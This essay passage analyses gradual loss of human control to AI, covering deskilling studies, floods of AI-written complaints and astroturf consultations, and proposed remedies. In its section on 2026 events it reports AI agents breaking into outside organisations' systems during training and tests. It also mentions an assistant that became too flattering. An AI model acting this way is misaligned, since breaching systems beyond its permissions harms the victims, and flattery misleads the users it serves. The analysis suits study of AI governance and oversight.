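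AI helps most obviously when people need to act together. The nurse's AI assistant could find other people who work late, draft a joint reply and keep track of who has signed it. But the bus company's assistant could organise supporters of the plan just as easily.

### Skills that fade

Whether people would notice and reverse the shift depends partly on whether they can still do the work. Some of the best direct evidence comes from medicine. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) studied four Polish centres where experienced doctors had begun using AI to highlight possible growths in the bowel. It looked only at examinations done without AI. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of patients in the three months before the AI arrived and in 22.4% in the three months afterwards. This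 was not a randomised trial, so something else, such as a heavier workload, could explain part of the drop.

*Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani and colleagues, 2025) reports a clearer result for people who are still learning, from a randomised trial with nearly a thousand secondary school pupils in Turkey. Pupils who practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot scored 48% better during practice than pupils without AI, but 17% worse in a later exam where nobody could use it. Another group used a version that gave hints prepared with teachers' help instead of full answers. Their practice scores rose even more, and they did about as well in the exam as the pupils without AI. So the harm depends a lot on how people use the product, and a company that sells assistants to ministries could in principle build the version that gives hints.

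An institution can lose a skill more completely than a person can. A doctor who has become less observant can retrain under somebody who hasn't. If the transport ministry hires no new buyers for fifteen years, the people who could have taught new ones will have retired, and the ministry will have to rebuild the skill from manuals or ask the assistant to teach it. To reverse the shift, the officials also need access to the files, a budget for the slower method, and a contract that lets them stop using the assistant.

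### Complaints and consultations full of AI-written text

People usually tell an institution that something has gone wrong by complaining, appealing or answering a consultation. This used to take effort, which kept the number of submissions manageable. *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (Schmitz, Hammond and Chan, 2026) studies what happens when AI removes much of that effort. It defines "flooding" as a surge caused by AI that seriously strains a service, either because more requests arrive or because each one is longer and more complicated.

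Their search of 12 countries found 84 likely cases in 11 of them. Government officials blamed AI in 58 cases, and news outlets or other outside sources did so in the other 26. Some German social courts, for example, attribute most of a 55% rise in court cases in 2025 to claims written with AI. In nearly all the surges, people seem to ask a chatbot for the text and then submit it by hand. The collection can't show how much of any surge AI caused, and only some of the surges began around the release of ChatGPT in 2022.

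Reports from Britain in November 2026 describe complaints becoming longer as well as more numerous. According to UA.News' *British institutions report influx of AI-generated complaints*, which relays an investigation by the Guardian, the head of an association of council lawyers says that a typical complaint used to be about two pages long and that most are now ten times longer. An office able to read 200 pages a week could once have dealt with 100 complaints in that time, but at 20 pages each it can now deal with only ten. Numbers have risen less sharply in some places. Transport for London received a record 4,769 requests for information in 2025–26, only 5% above the previous record.

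Officials can't simply discard long AI-written requests. Media Drum World's *AI clog* (2026) reports that the British information regulator's guidance treats AI-drafted requests like any others. In Estonia, the head of Põhja-Pärnumaa municipality told ERR News that hundreds of AI-written questions had delayed the planning of a wind farm because the law required the municipality to answer them before proceeding (*Courts, local government being inundated with sometimes comedic AI-generated submissions*).

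But many of the complaints are justified. Thomas writes in *AI-assisted emails to council adding to ‘volume and complexity’ of staff workload* that the leader of Newport council in Wales reported a 90% rise in valid complaints that the council believes people wrote with AI, and a 77% rise in invalid ones. If those figures are right, AI is helping people with real grievances to speak up. That strengthens the first link in the chain, even as it overloads the office that has to respond.

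Deliberate campaigns are more worrying. In June 2025 an air quality board in southern California voted 7 to 5 to reject rules that would have put fees on gas heaters. Its staff had estimated that the rules would prevent nearly 2,500 early deaths. A Los Angeles Times investigation, republished by Government Technology as *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, found that more than 20,000 of the comments opposing the rules came through a platform that advertises its use of AI to write letters. The board normally gets a handful of comments on an item. When its staff contacted a sample of the supposed senders, only five replied, and three of those knew nothing about their letters.

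It is less certain that the emails decided the vote. Nearly 40 local governments also opposed the rules, according to the consultant behind the campaign, and a federal prosecutor had threatened to sue. Nobody outside the campaign knows exactly what the AI did, and five replies are too few to estimate how many letters were fake. The timing is the clearest lesson. The agency suspected the emails, after a review of their language and metadata that it described to Planning Magazine, but twenty-two state and local officials were still asking for a formal investigation in March 2026, as Sierra Club's *California lawmakers urge Attorney General to investigate AI astroturf campaign* (2026) reports. By then the decision was nine months old. (The Sierra Club, an environmental group, had supported the rules.)

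The British government did better when it consulted the public on restricting disposable vapes in October 2023. IBTimes UK's *AI Bots Made Up 76% Of Responses In Failed Bid* reports a study which found that machines had produced 90,835 of the 118,756 responses. All but two of these opposed restrictions. Officials removed them after noticing that they came in rapid succession from a small group of internet addresses and repeated the same wording. Of the remaining responses, 79.6% supported restrictions. If officials had counted every response, support would have appeared to be roughly 19%.

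The campaign the officials caught was crude. A campaign that varied its wording, as the California platform offers to do, and sent each letter from a different address would be much harder to catch. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues describe a problem that remains even if every sender is real. Officials used to treat a long, well-argued letter as a sign that the sender cared a great deal or knew a lot, but they can no longer infer either from the letter.

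Not every consultation has this problem. Technology Policy Institute's *AI Isn’t Flooding FCC Comments (At Least Not Yet)* reports that a check of all the comments in two cases before America's communications regulator found very few written by AI. One of the cases had only 61 comments, though, and AI detectors make mistakes. The institute says an AI system wrote the post.

Government responses could do more lasting damage than the extra text. Schmitz and colleagues expect that governments can stop most floods of text, but the quickest methods are fees, limits and requirements to appear in person. These also keep out poor, busy and disabled people with good reasons to complain. Australia has considered bringing back fees for information requests, and UA.News reports that British ombudsmen are limiting the length of complaints and that one MP's office has stopped answering click-to-send campaigns.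 Each measure is sensible for the office that adopts it, but together they could make it harder for people to object to anything, including the growing use of AI.

### Would an aligned assistant warn its user?

An optimist could argue that aligned assistants would help people notice and reverse the shift. Hardly anybody wants to lose control of the decisions that shape their life, and an assistant aligned with its user would know that. It can read every public record, so it would notice that ministers had stopped rejecting advice, and it would tell her. It could find everyone else who had reason to worry, work out terms that most of them would accept, and offer each of them a pledge that took effect only after enough others had signed. It could also coach officials in the skills they were about to lose. An assistant that saw the loss of control coming and kept quiet would be failing its user,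 so it wouldn't be aligned. If this is right, gradual loss of control is the familiar alignment problem, and developers who solve that problem will also prevent the loss.

One reply is that a warning doesn't change incentives. Even if every institution in the earlier game between rivals had an assistant that explained the trap perfectly, each institution would still do better by delegating, so a loyal assistant would have to recommend it. A pledge wouldn't help unless somebody enforced it, because each signatory would do better by breaking it.

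The reply is much weaker where institutions delegate in order to work with partners. If 80 of the 100 institutions in that game agreed that delegation was harming them all and stopped on the same day, the 20 still delegating would be below the tipping point and would stop too, so nobody would have to police the agreement. The institutions only need a way to stop at the same time, which assistants could provide. Most real institutions probably face a mixture of the two games, so warnings would help, but less than the optimist hopes.

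Users may also prefer assistants that don't warn them. Claude's users tended to approve of conversations that could disempower them, and Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues argue that companies have a commercial reason to keep conversations smooth. However, in April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o after many users complained that it had become too flattering. Those users could see the flattery, but users are less likely to notice that a warning is missing or to want it back. They also soon start dismissing a warning that appears every day.

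This argument holds for assistants that companies tune to please their customers, but not for an assistant that does what its user would want on reflection. The optimist can fairly say that "aligned" means the second kind. The optimist then has to explain why companies would build this more demanding product and why customers would choose it, since better alignment methods would make it possible to build but wouldn't create demand for it.

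The third reply, that advice to individuals doesn't solve a collective problem, is the most convincing. *Safe Models Do Not Guarantee Safe Societies* (2026), an earlier draft by much the same group, assumes that AI systems share their users' intentions and values, and argues that institutions can fail anyway. A million polite, accurate submissions can still overwhelm an agency. The nurse's assistant writes twenty pages for her because everyone else's assistant does the same, and she might get less attention if it wrote two. It could write less to shorten the queue, but then it would be putting the public ahead of her.

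Users also want different things. Suppose the ministry decided to bring train buying back in-house. The supplier's assistant, perfectly aligned with the supplier, would warn the company early and help it lobby against the plan. Aligned assistants would help both the people who want to reverse the shift and those who profit from the way things are. Companies are usually better organised than passengers, so the assistants could easily help the companies more.

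The optimist's argument still has some force. If a change harms most people and benefits few, assistants could help the majority find one another and pass a law, which can change incentives in ways a warning can't. This is a good reason to want aligned assistants, but it doesn't guarantee that they would be enough.

### Resistance or resignation?

Jedlička (2026), a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, argues in *Why do we need social singularity?* that theories of gradual disempowerment portray people as far too passive. He objects that feedback in the accounts by Kasirzadeh and by Kulveit and colleagues only makes matters worse, because AI weakens an institution, the weakness leads to more AI, and hardly anybody fights back. In his view, a realistic forecast also needs feedback that counteracts the decline.

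People have often resisted new technology. English textile workers broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers broke threshing machines in the 1830s. American screenwriters went on strike in 2023 partly to win rules on AI, and other opponents of AI have gone on hunger strike or tried to poison the data that companies use for training. Jedlička adds that the workers AI now threatens are often highly skilled, which may make them better at organising than the weavers were. He also cites the psychological theory of reactance, according to which people who feel they are losing a valued freedom will try to get it back.

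Jedlička expects two political camps to form, one of people whose jobs and businesses depend on AI and one of people who have lost work or independence because of it. He doubts that everybody would lose control in the same way at the same time, because Europe has stronger social protection, China has tighter state control, and the United States mostly relies on voluntary rules. Fear of advanced AI could also change its development before it arrived, a break he calls a "social singularity". He points out that a prediction of unstoppable AI might prove false because it provokes people to stop it.

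Jedlička is right that a forecast in which nobody seriously objects for decades is hard to believe. But his examples are better evidence that people resist than that their resistance succeeds. The machine-breakers mostly lost, and he accepts that their direct impact was often short-lived. They could also see the machine that was taking their work. An official whose backlog has been cleared by AI doesn't feel that her freedom is threatened, so reactance, the urge to resist such threats, gives her no reason to object. People who depend on AI would also resist any attempt to reverse the shift, so more conflict would not necessarily lead to more correction.

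He also concedes that a failed revolt can strengthen the people in power. He grants that societies have often escaped technological traps before, but any that failed to escape are not around to be counted. He thinks events could follow the gradual scenario for a long time before unrest suddenly broke out, and by then people might have lost the skills needed for a different arrangement.

*Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) gives nearly the opposite account, set around 2049. AI-run media draw attention to dramatic, short-lived problems, and governments respond by moving money and experts from prevention to emergencies. Human deliberation starts to look like a delay, so governments bypass it, and the people who were good at it leave or get out of practice. Eventually nobody can challenge the AI's decisions, although elections continue.

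Sahoo models part of this process with an equation. In the model, an institution's human capacity to question AI falls each year by 8% multiplied by the share of decisions it delegates, and by another 9% if that capacity goes unused. If the institution delegates every decision and nobody practises, capacity falls by 17% a year and halves in under four years. Sahoo concludes that institutions pass a point of no return after 15 to 20 years, and that the usual remedies only delay it.

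The equation can't support that conclusion, because it has no term for hiring, training or practice. Capacity can therefore never rise, so Sahoo has assumed the decline. Trying other loss rates moves the point of no return to anywhere between 8 and 50 years but, for the same reason, doesn't remove it. Training that restored 17% a year would cancel the decline. The supporting case study is also flawed, because it gives American federal spending on prevention in 2007 as $150 billion, or about 86% of the budget. The whole budget was around $2.7 trillion, so the true share would be nearer 5%.

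The idea behind the model is more credible than its numbers, since governments do neglect slow problems when urgent ones fill the news. Sahoo also describes "legitimacy laundering", in which a formal right to object makes people accept decisions even though objections almost never succeed. An example would be a complaints page that sends every complaint to an AI system, where only one in ten thousand are upheld.

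Jedlička expects more resistance as AI spreads, while Sahoo expects challenges to AI decisions to become rarer. So far, the British complaints fit Jedlička's view of people's willingness to object and Sahoo's view of institutions' capacity to respond. But these complaints are about bins and parking, and mostly not about AI.

### What the AI companies did in 2026

Events in 2026 tested part of the chain at AI companies. Axios reported in August that OpenAI had paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks after its agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July. Anthropic's models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests, and Anthropic said in August that it had stopped outside cybersecurity evaluations and suspended riskier training for several weeks. In September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a call to "pace the frontier", or control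 how fast the most capable systems advance. According to the news agency ANI, OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed and promised to match Anthropic's commitment to let outside evaluators work inside the company. Later that month six technology companies signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors, which NDTV Profit describes as voluntary and legally unenforceable.

These events count against the idea that competition makes restraint impossible. Rivals stopped profitable work within weeks of discovering a problem, and one publicly matched another's promise. There were only a few of them, they could all see that something had gone wrong, and they had the technical staff to understand what it was.

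The pauses are weaker evidence about gradual loss of control. Each followed a specific, visible incident with a victim. If ministers reject slightly less advice each year, there may never be an incident that a company has to explain. The pauses were also short, and each company decided for itself when to resume. Pausing the training of new models doesn't stop ministries from delegating more to the models they already have. Reversing a gradual shift might require thousands of institutions to give up something that works, and a legally unenforceable accord with six signatories is weak evidence that they would.

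### Repairing the chain

| Remedy | Link it mainly repairs | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum human participation | Skills and means | Slower decisions and higher wage bills |
| Tests of reversibility | Detection, skills and means | Backlogs and mistakes during the test |
| Liability | Coordination, by changing incentives | Court cases, and less use of helpful AI |
| AI delegates that represent people | Coordination | Errors made in people's names, and identity checks |
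| Long-run monitoring | Detection | Years of expense, and surveillance of staff |

Minimum human participation means people must do a certain part of the work even if AI could do it. Some governments already do this on a small scale. The OECD's policy database describes one that used AI to summarise replies to a consultation on high-risk AI while staff still read and checked every reply. Estonian prosecutors review and sign every response that AI helps draft. MHCLG's *Using AI to support faster local plan consultation analysis* (2026) describes a British pilot in which AI helps sort replies about local building plans so that planners have more time for judgement. They will have that time only if their managers don't cut staff instead.

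Sahoo would require people to deliberate over the most important decisions even when AI would decide better, because the ability fades without use. He would also protect the budgets of institutions that work on prevention, so that the money couldn't be diverted to emergencies. He admits that both measures waste resources. Ministries could probably bear the cost, but a firm that kept people in charge while its rivals didn't might go bankrupt. Required deliberation is also easy to fake, since a tired official can sign a page without reading it.

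An organisation can test whether its reliance on AI is reversible by working without the AI for a while and recording what goes wrong. Organisations have done something similar with older technology. The US Naval Academy dropped lessons in navigating by the stars in the late 1990s and brought them back in 2015, partly in case an attack disabled satellite navigation. In 2013 the US aviation regulator urged airlines to have pilots fly by hand more often. A ministry that uses an AI assistant to write train specifications could write one in ten without it, and switch it off for a week each year. Hospitals and power grid operators would have to start with tasks where a mistake does little harm.

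Unlike the other remedies, this one can produce an incident even if the gradual shift never does. A failed test has a date and a list of things that nobody could do. It would give people a reason to act similar to the one the AI companies had in 2026, with much less harm. But it is hard to persuade an institution to do its job worse for a week in order to learn something embarrassing.

Liability could stop institutions from delegating too much to AI if it cost them more than they gained, after allowing for the chance of escaping detection. Courts have begun to punish careless use of AI. In February 2026 an Estonian appeal court cut a defence lawyer's fee by as much as two-thirds because his appeal relied on precedents that were invented or misdescribed. That lawyer's AI had made errors, whereas in a gradual loss of control the AI often gives good advice and the damage comes from everybody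 relying on it. No individual could easily show a court what she had lost, so a tax on certain kinds of delegation might work better than lawsuits. Both the tax and lawsuits would also discourage harmless uses of AI.

AI delegates would speak for people who lack the time or knowledge to speak for themselves. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) proposes a modest version. Agencies would publish AI-written, plain-language explanations of proposed rules, and AI would help citizens set out what they know in a structured form. That could make consultations fairer, since organisations that can pay for experts now dominate them. The explanations would not be legally binding, and the agency would still have to answer comments on the actual rule.

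Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues prefer to change what people submit. On some platforms, participants vote on short statements instead of writing letters, and software identifies those that opposing groups agree on. Taiwan used this method in 2015 when deciding how to regulate Uber. Another option is a panel of randomly chosen citizens, which is hard to flood because nobody can volunteer for it. Both methods help with the second link, agreement, which most other remedies don't address. But a platform must verify that each participant is one real person, and the checks could exclude people without the right documents and take away everyone else's privacy.

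A more ambitious delegate that answered every consultation in the nurse's name would create the problem it was meant to solve, because she would have a say in more decisions but know less about each. Requiring her to approve the delegate's aims every few months and handle an occasional consultation herself would reduce the danger, but it would take up some of the time she had hoped to save.

Long-run monitoring would track whether people still decide, object and get results. Sahoo suggests measuring how long experts in prevention stay in their jobs, how often people challenge AI recommendations, and whether departments can still coordinate without AI. These indicators are reasonable, though his model is unconvincing. Schmitz and colleagues have done some of this work by compiling yearly figures for 12 public services from 2018 to 2025, and they want governments to check in advance which services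 a surge would hit hardest. RAND's planned agency audits would also be a form of monitoring.

Monitoring is only useful if it starts early. If a ministry starts counting how often its officials challenge the assistant's advice only after they have stopped doing so, the count will be stable, and the ministry may mistake that for a good sign.
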